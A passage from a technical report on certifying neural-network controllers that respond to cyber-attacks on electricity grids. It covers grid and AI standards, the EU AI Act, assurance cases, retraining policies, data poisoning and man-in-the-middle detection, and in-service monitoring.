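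A year of shadow operation will probably include no serious attack. Testers can add simulated attacks by falsifying the shadow controller's copy of the readings while operators continue to receive the true ones. The controller then faces false readings along with real weather, demand and equipment failures, at no risk to customers. The method works less well for attacks that change the grid itself, because testers need a simulator to calculate how every reading would have changed.

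## What standards and laws require today

None of the main standards and laws for electricity grids sets out how to certify a learned controller that responds to cyber-attacks. The closest ones cover related questions, such as whether the grid survives a list of faults, who can log in to its computers, or how often a protective device will fail. The table runs from rules for whole grids to a standard for neural networks.

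| Rule | What it covers | Who checks | Binding? | Faults or attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC TPL-001 | Simulated loss of lines, generators and other equipment | Grid planners, audited by NERC's regional bodies | Yes, in the US and much of Canada | Faults |
| NERC PRC-012 | Automatic schemes that trip equipment | The area's reliability coordinator | Yes, as above | Faults |
| NERC CIP | Security of utilities' control computers | Auditors from the regional bodies | Yes, as above | Attackers |
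| EU network code on cybersecurity | Security of companies that affect cross-border power flows | National authorities | Yes, in the EU | Attackers |
| IEC 62443 | Security of industrial control products and systems | Private certifiers | Only through a law or contract | Attackers |
| IEEE 1547 | Response of inverters and small generators to grid disturbances | Test laboratories | Where regulators or utilities adopt it | Faults |
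| IEEE 1547.3 | Security advice for the same equipment | Nobody | No | Attackers |
| UL 2941 | Security of inverters and other distributed equipment | Test laboratories | Only if a regulator or buyer requires it | Attackers |
| IEC 61508 | Reliability of protective electronics and software | Manufacturers and assessors | Only through a law or contract | Mainly faults |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Use of AI in safety functions | Nobody | No | Mainly faults |
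| ISO/IEC 24029 | Robustness of neural networks | Whoever applies it | No | Either |

### Planning rules and automatic schemes

TPL-001 makes the N-1 rule binding. Every year, planners simulate the loss of single components and of certain combinations, such as a short circuit followed by a breaker that fails to open. They must plan a remedy if the grid would break its limits.

The standard mentions cyber-attacks only in a list of extreme events, as one possible cause of losing two power stations at once. The same list includes wildfires and the loss of a gas pipeline. If a simulation shows the loss spreading across the grid, planners must evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but they don't have to adopt any. The standard also specifies the damage in advance, so the simulation doesn't include an attacker who watches the response and acts again.

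PRC-012 comes closest to an approval process for an attack responder. It covers remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined conditions on the grid and then trip generators, disconnect load or rearrange lines. The owner of a new or functionally changed scheme must submit the design to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees a wide area of the grid, and resolve any problems the coordinator finds before using the scheme. Planners re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years. Unless the scheme's impact is limited, they check that the grid would still meet its requirements if one component of the scheme failed or made the scheme act at the wrong time.

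This review is binding, takes place before the scheme operates, and considers the effect on the grid. But planners only have to consider one faulty component, whereas an attacker can falsify several readings and choose the worst moment. A neural network also fits the definition poorly, because it may act on combinations of readings that nobody predetermined, so its owner could argue that the review does not apply.

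### Security rules for grid companies

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are meant to protect the grid against attackers. They cover computers whose loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes, which would include many learned controllers that respond to attacks. Utilities sort these computers into high, medium and low impact, and the strictest rules apply to the top two categories. Auditors check passwords, network boundaries, staff access and software updates. If a utility retrains a controller and treats the new weights as a software change, it must confirm that its security controls still work, but it doesn't have to show that the controller's decisions are sound.

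The stricter rules cover a shrinking share of the grid, according to NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026). Most control equipment is now in the low-impact category or below it. A power station generally enters the medium-impact category at 1,500 MW, so a 100 MW battery falls far below the threshold. Companies that remotely control many small batteries or solar sites don't have to meet even the minimum requirements, although one breach could affect hundreds of megawatts.

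In March 2026, the US energy regulator approved CIP-003-11, a NERC standard meant to make coordinated attacks through many low-impact systems harder (FERC, 2026). It will require utilities to authenticate remote users, protect login details in transit and look for malicious traffic. These controls make a break-in less likely, but they don't limit what an intruder can do to the grid afterwards.

The gap in the protection of readings is more serious for an attack responder. CIP-012 protects data only on links between control centres. Readings from a power station or substation, and the signals for automatic generation control, may cross a telephone company's network without encryption. Many of the protocols in use also cannot detect altered data. NERC recommends extending the protection to these links. Until that happens, compliance with the CIP standards is not evidence that false readings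 will be small or rare, so a certificate needs another basis for its limit on them.

Under Europe's network code on cybersecurity, in force since June 2024, authorities classify companies by how much an attack on them could disrupt cross-border electricity flows, and those with the greatest potential impact must meet stricter security controls. The companies must also assess their risks repeatedly, and these assessments could supply material for an attack set because they consider which systems an attacker might reach and what would follow. However, the code sets no limit on unserved energy and has no test for a controller's decisions.

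### What equipment tests show

IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, defines four security levels. They range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against attackers with advanced methods, extensive resources and knowledge of industrial equipment. The levels describe the attacker's skill, but certifying a controller also requires knowing what the attacker can do to the grid. An attacker with a stolen password may reach 400 small batteries, for example, while a more skilled attacker may reach only one.

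The standard requires a function similar to a backup controller. If an attack prevents normal operation, a system must be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state. The owner has to choose that state, and one that is safe for a single device may be dangerous for the grid. Dropping to zero output may seem safe for one battery, but it isn't safe if hundreds of discharging batteries do it together.

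IEEE 1547 covers equipment on local networks, such as rooftop solar inverters and small batteries. For example, these devices must stay connected for nearly five minutes when frequency is between 57 and 58.8 Hz, because disconnecting could worsen a power shortage. Laboratories test this by exposing a device to abnormal voltages and frequencies. IEEE 1547.3 adds cybersecurity advice, and laboratories can use UL 2941 to test features such as access control and software updates.

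A device could pass all these tests and still take part in an attack. In the attack that Roberts and colleagues simulated, the solar inverters followed their settings exactly, but the settings were bad. Laboratories also test devices one at a time or in small numbers, so they would not detect an oscillation that appears only when hundreds of learned controllers interact.

### Functional safety and neural networks

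IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronics and software that protect people from dangerous equipment. It sets four safety integrity levels. A device that rarely has to act meets the level 2 rate if it fails fewer than 1 in 100 times when needed, and the level 3 rate if it fails fewer than 1 in 1,000 times. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 300 independent trials without a failure to show the level 2 rate by testing alone.

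The failure rates in IEC 61508 suit random faults, such as worn-out components, but not an attacker who can choose the conditions under which the controller fails. The standard recommends a security analysis where attacks are foreseeable, but its failure rates are still not worst-case limits.

The standard's 2010 edition also lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" in software at levels 2 to 4. Engineers may still use it, but they are expected to justify doing so.

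ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, addresses the use of AI in safety functions. It sorts the technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. It also considers how close the AI is to the safety decision, and a learned controller that trips generators is in the most demanding position. If a verified backup can always override the controller, engineers could argue that the backup performs the safety function and that the controller only affects how often the backup acts. That argument is weaker under attack, because an attacker may be able to trigger the backup at will.

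The report contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a product to it. ISO and IEC have been developing a more prescriptive successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It would give assessors a firmer basis for their assessments, but a general specification cannot specify how much load an attacker can switch or how many customers may lose power.

ISO/IEC 24029 is the closest match to the network verification described earlier. Its first part surveys ways to assess the robustness of neural networks, and its second, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods. An engineer could follow it to prove that a network never sheds load when grid frequency is high. The engineer has to choose the input range and the property to prove, and the standard sets no pass criteria for grid controllers.

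Xie finds a similar gap between general AI frameworks and power engineering. The frameworks have few links to grid standards, such as IEC 61850 for communication and the IEEE C37 series for protection, and don't fully address decisions that must be validated within milliseconds or minutes.

### Does the EU AI Act cover an attack responder?

The EU AI Act regulates AI according to its use, and its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. The European Commission's advice page *Critical Infrastructure* explains that failures of such systems could endanger lives and disrupt society and the economy.

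It is less clear whether an attack responder is a safety component. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but are not necessary for it to function. It excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". An attack responder exists because of cyber-attacks, so its manufacturer might claim the exclusion.

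The manufacturer could point to the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines cybersecurity to include protecting both computer systems and people affected by cyber threats. Those people include customers in a blackout caused by hackers.

The opposite case is that the responder physically protects the grid when it trips a generator or disconnects load, as a relay does, and a wrong action could leave a hospital or a heating system without power. The word "solely" also matters, because a responder that acts on any dangerous change in frequency handles ordinary faults as well as attacks.

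The designs described earlier would probably fall on different sides of the line.

| Design | What it does | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Haider and colleagues' sensor shuffling | Changes the labels on readings to expose tampering | Outside, as cybersecurity |
| Algikar and colleagues' virtual power plant | Makes small power changes to detect an attack | Unclear, but mainly a detector |
| Georgia Tech's GridLogic | Holds commands that might endanger the grid | Unclear |
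| Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues' batteries | Restores line flows and voltages after an attack | Probably inside |
| Maiti and Dey's responder | Trips generators and sheds load after attacks or faults | Probably inside |
| Cui and colleagues' frequency controller | Steadies frequency in normal operation | Possibly outside, if the grid cannot function without it |

The last row is surprising, because a controller that the grid constantly depends on can do at least as much harm as an emergency controller. The Act's definition of a safety component may still cover the constantly used controller, since the 2024 text includes components whose failure endangers people or property. But the recital supports a narrower reading for infrastructure.

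The European Commission set out its interpretation in May in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, the draft clearly distinguishes safety components from cybersecurity components and leaves out systems with no direct protective function. Neither point settles the status of a responder that performs both safety and cybersecurity functions. Such guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

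The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, regardless of human involvement. A manufacturer therefore could not avoid the high-risk category just by having a person approve each action. The intended purpose includes what the manufacturer writes in its manuals and advertising, so a company that sells its product as a way to keep the power on would struggle to argue that the product serves only cybersecurity.

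Eurelectric (2025), the European electricity industry association, asked the Commission to classify as high-risk only AI that directly affects safety components in electricity supply, and to leave out supporting software. Even this narrow definition would probably include a controller that can open breakers. The stronger reading seems to be that such a controller is high-risk, though a system that only detects attacks probably is not.

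### What the Act would require

Article 15 sets separate requirements for faults and attacks. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. The systems must also resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against corrupted training data and against inputs designed to make the model err.

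These duties mainly protect the AI system, and the grid only indirectly. Suppose an attacker switches on 100 MW of appliances in the example grid without tampering with the responder's software or readings. The responder faces a severe disturbance, but nobody has attacked the responder itself, so the duty to resist outsiders may not apply. The general duty to be as resilient as possible to faults and errors still would. Article 15 sets no frequency band, attack size or limit on unserved energy for either duty.

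Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance, which should make it harder to loosen a requirement after a failed check. But probabilistic thresholds, like the failure rates in IEC 61508, are better suited to faults than to attacks.

For most high-risk uses, including electricity supply, the developer does its own conformity assessment. It prepares the technical documents, checks its own quality system and declares that the product complies. Authorities can investigate later, but no independent body has to examine the controller before it is first used. This check is weaker than the one under PRC-012 in North America, where the reliability coordinator reviews a scheme in advance.

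The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing detailed standards for the Act's requirements. Developers who follow a standard that the EU has officially listed are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Delays in this work were one reason the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Even with general standards on robustness and cybersecurity, someone would still have to specify the grid and the attacker.

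### Retraining and the start dates

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is either a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act, or a change to the system's intended purpose. A controller that keeps learning can change without a new assessment if the developer described those changes in the original documents.

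If a developer plans to retrain a responder every month with the same limits on its actions, and the original documents cover this plan properly, the retrained versions do not have to go through the procedure again. But a grid company that retrains the responder in an unforeseen way that affects compliance takes on the developer's legal duties.

The rule covers changes to the AI system, not to the grid around it. A new battery platform could double the power an attacker controls, or the closure of a power station could halve the grid's inertia. Either event could invalidate a technical claim, but neither would clearly require a new assessment under this rule, because the responder itself would not have changed.

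The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone these duties. According to the National Law Review, the start date for critical infrastructure and other stand-alone high-risk uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, Leaseurope gives the new date as 2 August 2028.

Responders already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A private grid company that installed a responder in 2027 and kept its design could therefore run it for years without an assessment under the Act.

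### Guidance from security agencies

The most specific official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is voluntary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published it in December 2025. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies observe that international AI standards are mostly designed for office and business computing, and warn that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure.

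They advise owners to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before choosing AI. For a learned controller that responds to cyber-attacks, the comparison should include simple backup controllers and faster relays.

CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. This advice is the hardest to follow because a controller responding to an attack may have less than a second to act, too little time for an operator to approve its actions.

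Human control would therefore have to come before and after the emergency. Operators could decide in advance which equipment the responder may use, how much load it may disconnect and when it must hand over to the backup. After it has acted, they could decide whether to reconnect customers or switch the responder off. This fits the advice to add points for human intervention based on safety thresholds or independent sensors, but it gives operators less control than approving each action would. An operator who relies on this arrangement needs stronger evidence beforehand, because nobody will catch a mistake in the first seconds.

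The agencies recommend testing the AI system on simple set-ups first, then running tests on realistic equipment that is not in service, including hardware-in-the-loop tests. They say the system should go into operation for further trials only after enough of this testing. They also recommend regular attempts to break the system. They don't define how much testing is enough or how capable the simulated attackers should be.

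The agencies' advice on failures resembles the backup designs described earlier. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should set thresholds for when it does so. Owners should also plan how to bypass or replace the AI, record its decisions separately from those of people and other machines, and train staff to work without it. The agencies do not discuss an attacker who deliberately triggers the fallback.

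The agencies advise owners to keep updating AI models with new operating data, which conflicts with certification as it stands. Each update changes the weights that a proof covers, so owners would have to check every new version before installing it.

The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI permanent access to that network. This works for software that predicts when a generator will need maintenance. But an attack responder has to send commands to equipment, so it would need to run inside the control network, where a break-in could do the most damage.

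NERC's publications on AI do not add binding rules for such controllers. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, sent to the US Department of Energy in response to an October 2023 executive order, focuses on how AI could make the grid more reliable. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations does not impose duties on utilities. The main recommendations of its 2026 roadmap cover stronger logins, basic security practices and safer communications, but do not include a test for AI controllers.

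### What no current rule requires

The five parts of a technical claim show how far the existing rules go.

| Part of the claim | Nearest existing requirement | What nobody has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Grid model | TPL-001 requires planners to simulate the grid | A model of the grid and the learned controller together, with a limit on its errors |
| Attack set | IEC 62443 ranks attackers by skill, and the EU network code requires risk assessments | The megawatts, devices and readings that an attacker can change |
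| Starting conditions | TPL-001 covers times of high and low demand | Battery charge and reserves when an attack begins |
| Requirement | Planning rules limit frequency, voltage and line flows after listed faults | A limit on unserved energy under attack |
| Strength of evidence | IEC 61508 sets failure rates, and the AI Act requires test thresholds | A proof or a stated search effort for the worst attack |

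A company could voluntarily combine these rules into something much closer to a certificate. It could take the attack set from a European risk assessment, use the planners' grid model, prove properties of the neural network with the methods in ISO/IEC 24029 and submit the case to a reliability coordinator. But no rule requires these pieces to use the same assumptions. For example, the security team might assume that an intruder can reach 400 batteries, while the planners test the loss of one power station.

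The rules also don't address several risks that arise only because an attacker chooses its actions. They don't require anyone to test a responder against opponents trained to defeat it, or to show that its backup still works when an attacker triggers the backup repeatedly. Nor do they require the developer to give the tester the neural network's weights.

### Are new rules needed?

Supporters of the existing approach can argue that grid rules should focus on results, because customers need a stable supply whether a relay, a person or a neural network provides it. A utility that breaks a binding NERC standard can already face fines of more than $1 million per violation per day, which is a strong reason to test a new controller carefully. Rules written for neural networks could soon be out of date, and they might not cover a badly designed conventional controller that is just as dangerous.

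Another objection to requiring certification is its cost. NERC argues for targeted changes to its security standards and warns against adding compliance requirements indiscriminately. In its roadmap, NERC found persistent gaps in basic practices such as keeping lists of equipment and installing software updates. Utilities might prevent more blackouts by spending money on closing those gaps than on certifying an experimental controller. Verification methods are also immature, so a law that demanded a complete proof for a national grid would in effect ban learned responders.

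These arguments work well for faults, because planners have a reasonable list of faults to test, but they are weaker for attacks. Testing against a performance standard reveals a controller's failures only if the tests include the situations that cause them, and present standards don't require a search for those situations. A fine comes after the blackout, when an attacker has already found the weakness. One company's controller can also black out its neighbours' customers, so the company may not bear all the losses from a mistake.

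Published research gives some reason for caution about leaving the tests to developers. Maiti and Dey loosened their frequency requirement after a failed check and reported doing so, but a company selling a product might not disclose such a change.

A separate licensing system for AI may still be unnecessary. In North America, regulators could extend PRC-012 so that it clearly covers learned controllers that trip equipment or redirect large amounts of power. The reliability coordinator would review each controller against an agreed set of attacks as well as single component failures, and require a stated limit on unserved energy. The same rule could cover conventional controllers, since attackers can exploit those too.

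Europe could use the risk assessments under its network code to choose which attacks controllers are tested against, and require an independent review for controllers above a certain size. Size should be measured across all the equipment a controller can command, not site by site.

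## Combining the evidence and renewing it when the controller changes

Someone has to check that the results from a company's security team, grid planners and software testers fit together. Engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes it as a hierarchy in which evidence supports the lower claims and those claims support the top claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) says that for an argument to be valid under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, evidence must support every claim and must itself be valid.

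*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim identify the versions of the system and the model, the operating conditions, who has authority over the system and how much risk is acceptable. For the 1,000 MW example grid, the claim could be that version 7 of the battery controller meets the earlier requirement (59.5 to 60.5 Hz, and at most 20 MWh unserved in the first hour) against every attack in the earlier set (up to 100 MW of appliances, and readings shifted by up to 0.05 Hz).

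### An assurance case for the example grid

The results in this table are as fictional as the grid.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Network bound | The controller corrects by 400 to 900 MW per hertz for readings up to 0.5 Hz from normal | The installed weights are the ones the verifier checked |
| Closed-loop proof | Frequency stays within 0.24 Hz of normal, plus an allowance for delay | The attacker stays within the attack set, and the inertia constant H is at least 4 seconds |
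| Backup controller | It takes over before frequency leaves the band or unserved energy passes 20 MWh | The monitor's readings are wrong by at most 0.05 Hz, and the learned controller can worsen a shortage by at most 50 MW |
| Attack tests | No trained attacker broke the requirement | The simulator resembles the grid, and the search was thorough |
| Hardware tests | The learned controller acts within 0.15 seconds and the backup within 0.2 seconds | Equipment on the grid is as fast as equipment in the laboratory |

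The correction in the first row includes both battery power and disconnected customers, because batteries that already supply 150 MW have only 50 MW left. The 0.24 Hz comes from the bound for a single area, with the weakest permitted response:

(1 + 4 × 0.05) ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.24.

This calculation assumes the response is immediate. The full proof has to include the delay measured in the hardware tests, so the two kinds of evidence depend on each other.

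*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) sets out six stages for building a safety argument, from defining the safety claim to testing the controller in the full system. A simulator used for training must reproduce the real system's behaviour and cover its operating conditions. An independent team writes the verification plan, and if the controller fails verification, its developers may have to return to an earlier stage.

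In their example, a delivery vehicle must, in at least 60 per cent of missions, reach its destination before its energy runs out. The same stages would have to produce a worst-case claim for a controller that faces an attacker.

### How one wrong assumption spreads

Suppose the attacker can in fact shift the readings by 0.2 Hz. The formula now gives a deviation of 0.36 Hz, which is still inside the band, but that bound no longer follows from the evidence. A 0.36 Hz deviation plus a 0.2 Hz shift could put the readings 0.56 Hz from normal, and the verifier checked the network only up to 0.5 Hz.

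The backup also fails if its monitor uses the same meters. Engineers set the monitor to switch to the backup at a reading of 59.78 Hz, which allows for a measurement error of 0.05 Hz and for the drop of about 0.23 Hz that can occur before the backup takes effect. If the error is 0.2 Hz, the true frequency may already be 59.58 Hz when the monitor switches, and it could fall to 59.35 Hz before the backup takes effect.

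The attack tests don't help either, because the simulated attackers never shifted a reading by more than 0.05 Hz. The network bound and the hardware timings are still correct, but they can't support the top claim without the other evidence.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without accounting for common causes of failure. If the proof and the backup each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, both would be wrong in one case out of 10,000. Here a single wrong figure makes both wrong, so a 1 per cent chance of error in that figure means at least a 1 per cent chance that both are wrong. Giving the monitor its own well-protected meter would make the proof and the backup more independent.

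*Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for engineers to search systematically for "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail, and to record how they answered each one. One defeater for the example is that all the meters might share a communication link. Another is that an attacker might take control of the batteries, which would defeat the whole case.

### Why the evidence expires

The certificate can become invalid even if the controller stays the same. Suppose solar farms and batteries replace enough conventional generators to cut the inertia constant from 4 seconds to 2. At the strongest permitted response, this lowers the longest tolerable delay to about 0.125 seconds. The controller's delay is 0.15 seconds, so the frequency would swing more and more widely.

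Switching a line can also invalidate the evidence. For example, it can weaken the connection between two parts of the grid so much that a model with a single frequency no longer describes the grid. Xie finds that studies of AI for grids often neglect such changes in layout. A controller can become less accurate when its inputs stop resembling its training data, which CISA and its partner agencies call model drift. Attackers also learn, and may find a weakness that the testers' search missed.

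The damage depends on what changed.

| Change | Network bound | Closed-loop proof | Backup | Attack tests | Hardware tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network of the same size | repeat | valid if the new network meets the same bound | valid | repeat | probably valid |
| Inertia constant falls to 2 seconds | valid | fails | fails | repeat | valid |
| A major line opens | valid | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | valid |
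| Readings can be wrong by 0.2 Hz | valid, but too narrow | fails | fails | repeat | valid |

The top row shows the advantage of building the argument from separate parts. The closed-loop proof uses only the range from 400 to 900 MW per hertz, so it can also cover any retrained network that stays in that range.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose software to track these links. When a monitor detects a broken assumption, the software reopens the claims that depend on it. After a change, it sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then decide what to redo first based on the estimated cost of new evidence and the safety stakes. The paper cites earlier findings that people do most of this work by hand, which is costly and error-prone, and tend to overestimate how much a change affects.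 The researchers have so far implemented only the design stage, for a simulated nuclear inspection robot, so the monitoring and repair stages remain untested.

### Four policies for updates

The simplest policy is to freeze the controller. Its network bound then never expires, but attackers have longer to exploit any weakness they find. The grid still changes, so engineers have to renew the other evidence.

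If every update must be re-verified, the old version stays in service until the new one passes. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, consider complete re-evaluation often impractical because of the computation required, the delay or missing training data. Adding up times from the studies described earlier gives a rough total of 42 hours before any hardware test. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues' battery controller took 27.6 hours to train, Maiti and Dey's verification took 20 minutes, and Andam and colleagues' search for attacks took about 1,400 processor-hours per controller, or about 14 hours on 100 processors. The systems were very different, but the network proof may take far less time than training and attack tests.

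Engineers can save some of that time by reusing results from earlier checks. The method in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) starts checking an updated network from the case splits used to check the old one. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports speedups of up to 1.9 times for a series of related questions about one unchanged network. Its saved results remain valid when the new question is a narrower version of the old one, so they wouldn't apply to a larger attack set.

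Another option is to repair the controller instead of retraining it, since retraining can introduce new failures anywhere. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the results of a failed check to add constraints where the controller went wrong. For a type of controller that compiles into a logic circuit, the repair changes nothing outside the targeted regions. They repaired controllers in three simulated tasks, none involving a power grid.

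#### Updates inside a pre-approved range

Engineers can also certify a range of weights in advance and let the controller learn freely inside it. Suppose a single weight of 6 sets the controller's response, meaning 600 MW per hertz, and any value from 4 to 9 is safe. Software finds the largest safe range centered on 6, which runs from 4 to 8. If training produces a weight of 9.5, the software reduces it to 8. It would also reduce 8.5 to 8, even though 8.5 is safe, so keeping the check simple means losing some good updates.

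For real networks, the software bounds the outputs over a range of values for each weight, much as a verifier bounds them over a range of values for each input. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues limit the average error over a distribution of data, which suits random faults better than attacks. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning and requires the policy to choose a safe action in every state where an unsafe one exists.

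They tested it on small grid worlds, such as a 4-by-4 frozen lake with holes to avoid. After ordinary retraining on a new arrangement of holes, the program stayed safe on the old lake in only 10 per cent of runs. A common method that discourages changes to important weights raised this to 60 per cent. With the certified range, the program stayed safe in every run and still did as well as the others on the new lake. On a larger, 8-by-8 lake, its performance on the new task fell slightly.

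However, the guarantee covers only the old task, which for a grid means the old attack set. The range may contain no good response to a new attack. The method also needs a finite list of states, which a grid doesn't have.

The FDA lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices get planned changes approved in advance. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker describes the changes, how it will test them and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker doesn't need a new submission for each change. A grid operator could get similar approval for retraining a controller within fixed limits, but its plan can't cover an attack that nobody has foreseen.

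#### Learning behind a fixed shield

The fastest policy is to let the controller keep learning behind a shield, whose guarantee doesn't depend on the controller's weights. But Anisimov and colleagues point out that a shield can hide the fact that the controller no longer behaves safely on its own. If the shield used to block 1 per cent of the controller's orders and now blocks 30 per cent, the controller has become much more dependent on it, so the operator should record every blocked order.

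| Policy | When a better response to a new attack becomes available | What remains guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Only when the operator replaces the controller | The old claim, while its assumptions hold |
| Re-verify every update | After days or weeks | The old claim until the new version passes |
| Pre-approved range | As soon as retraining ends, if the range contains one | The old claim |
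| Fixed shield | As fast as the controller learns | Whatever the shield alone guarantees |

None of these policies automatically extends the guarantee to a new kind of attack. Someone still has to add that kind of attack to the attack set and produce evidence that covers it.

### Attacks on the learning itself

Before attacking the grid directly, an attacker who can influence training could add false examples to the data to teach the controller to respond badly to one rare pattern of readings. Random tests would probably never produce that pattern. Trying to prove a property over the whole input range would reveal the fault if the bad response broke that property, however the network acquired its weights. A certified range also limits the effect of poisoned updates, because its guarantee holds whatever data the developer uses.

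The proof offers less protection if engineers used the same poisoned data to build the grid model. They should therefore compare the model with measurements from a separate source. CISA and its partners also warn that a central store of operating data can help attackers plan more targeted damage.

Falsified feedback is a problem for controllers that learn on the live grid. In a man-in-the-middle attack, an intruder between the equipment and the controller sends the controller believable readings while steering the equipment into a different state. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) studies a controller that has no model of the system and has learned only how much reward to expect from each action. If the readings are genuine, that expectation should on average equal the immediate reward plus the discounted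 value of the next state, so a persistent gap is a sign of falsified readings.

Their method is guaranteed to detect the attack, with high probability and without false alarms, only if

Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε.

Here Φ is the smallest gap caused by the attacker's errors about the system, ε is an upper limit on the error in the controller's expectations, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.5, the gap must exceed 1.4. If the attacker falsifies readings only a tenth of the time, the gap must be ten times as large. In effect, the controller's model of the system must be more accurate than the attacker's.

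Rani and Franceschetti also prove that, whatever the detection method, if the attacker observes the system for twice as long, the controller must in the long run learn for about twice as long. For their own method, the required learning time also grows in proportion to (1 + γ)² ÷ (1 − γ)³. Raising γ from 0.4 to 0.99 multiplies that factor by more than 400,000, so a controller that plans far ahead may need an impractical amount of experience.

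The experiments used a random walk over 11 positions, and the boundary between likely and unlikely detection was nearly straight, as the theory predicts. The theory covers only finite systems. Its guarantee holds as the number of readings grows without limit, so it doesn't ensure detection within the seconds that an attack responder has. The theory also assumes that the controller learned from genuine feedback before the attack began.

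A controller that learns on the live grid explores by varying its actions, and an attacker who eavesdrops can learn the system's behaviour from the results. Training offline avoids much of this exposure. For learning on the live grid, Mukherjee and Adetola (2021), in *A Secure Learning Control Strategy via Dynamic Camouflaging for Unknown Dynamical Systems*, add a disguise that changes the system's apparent behaviour during learning, and that the designer knows and can correct for. They tested the method on a benchmark grid model, but it assumes linear equations and a protected place to add the disguise.

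An attacker could also replace the finished model file. The verifier should record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the equipment should check the installed weights against it at every start and regularly afterwards. This checks that the network in service is the one the proof covers, but it wouldn't reveal a change made before verification or a change to the software that carries out the network's commands.

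### Monitoring in service

Each assumption in the assurance case needs a monitor where possible, and a decision about what happens when it fails.

| Trigger in the example | Response |
|---|---|
| Two independent frequency meters differ by more than 0.05 Hz | The backup takes over at once, using a protected meter |
| The controller takes more than 0.15 seconds to act | The backup takes over at once |
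| The weights don't match their fingerprint | The backup takes over and investigators keep a copy of the file |
| Batteries supply more than 150 MW or hold less than 200 MWh | Operators start other generators, and the certificate doesn't apply until reserves recover |
| The inertia constant is forecast to fall below 4 seconds | Operators keep more generators running or suspend the controller beforehand |
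| Investigators find that attackers can control the batteries | The operator suspends the certificate until engineers have evidence for the larger attack set |

An attacker may set off these triggers on purpose, for instance by making two meters disagree, so the limit on unserved energy has to cover repeated suspensions.

*CUBICS* (2026) criticises monitors that report whether a limit has been broken without estimating how likely a failure is. Abeywickrama and colleagues would give each claim a confidence score and reopen the claim when its score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. Such scores are useful for ageing equipment and unusual weather but less so against attackers, because a year without an attack may only mean that an intruder is waiting.

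The log should record the readings, the orders, the version of the weights and every action by the shield or backup. For the battery controller, the 95 inputs and 15 outputs would take up about 7.6 gigabytes a day at 100 actions a second and eight bytes per number, which is easy to store. The operator should keep a copy where an intruder in the control network can't change it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes feeding such records back into the assurance case, where they can strengthen or invalidate a claim. Staff interventions would also count as evidence, since they show where the system reaches its limits.

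Returning to manual control means that the backup and the fixed relays handle the first seconds, while operators choose generator outputs and reconnect customers. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills to work without it, and that false alarms distract staff.

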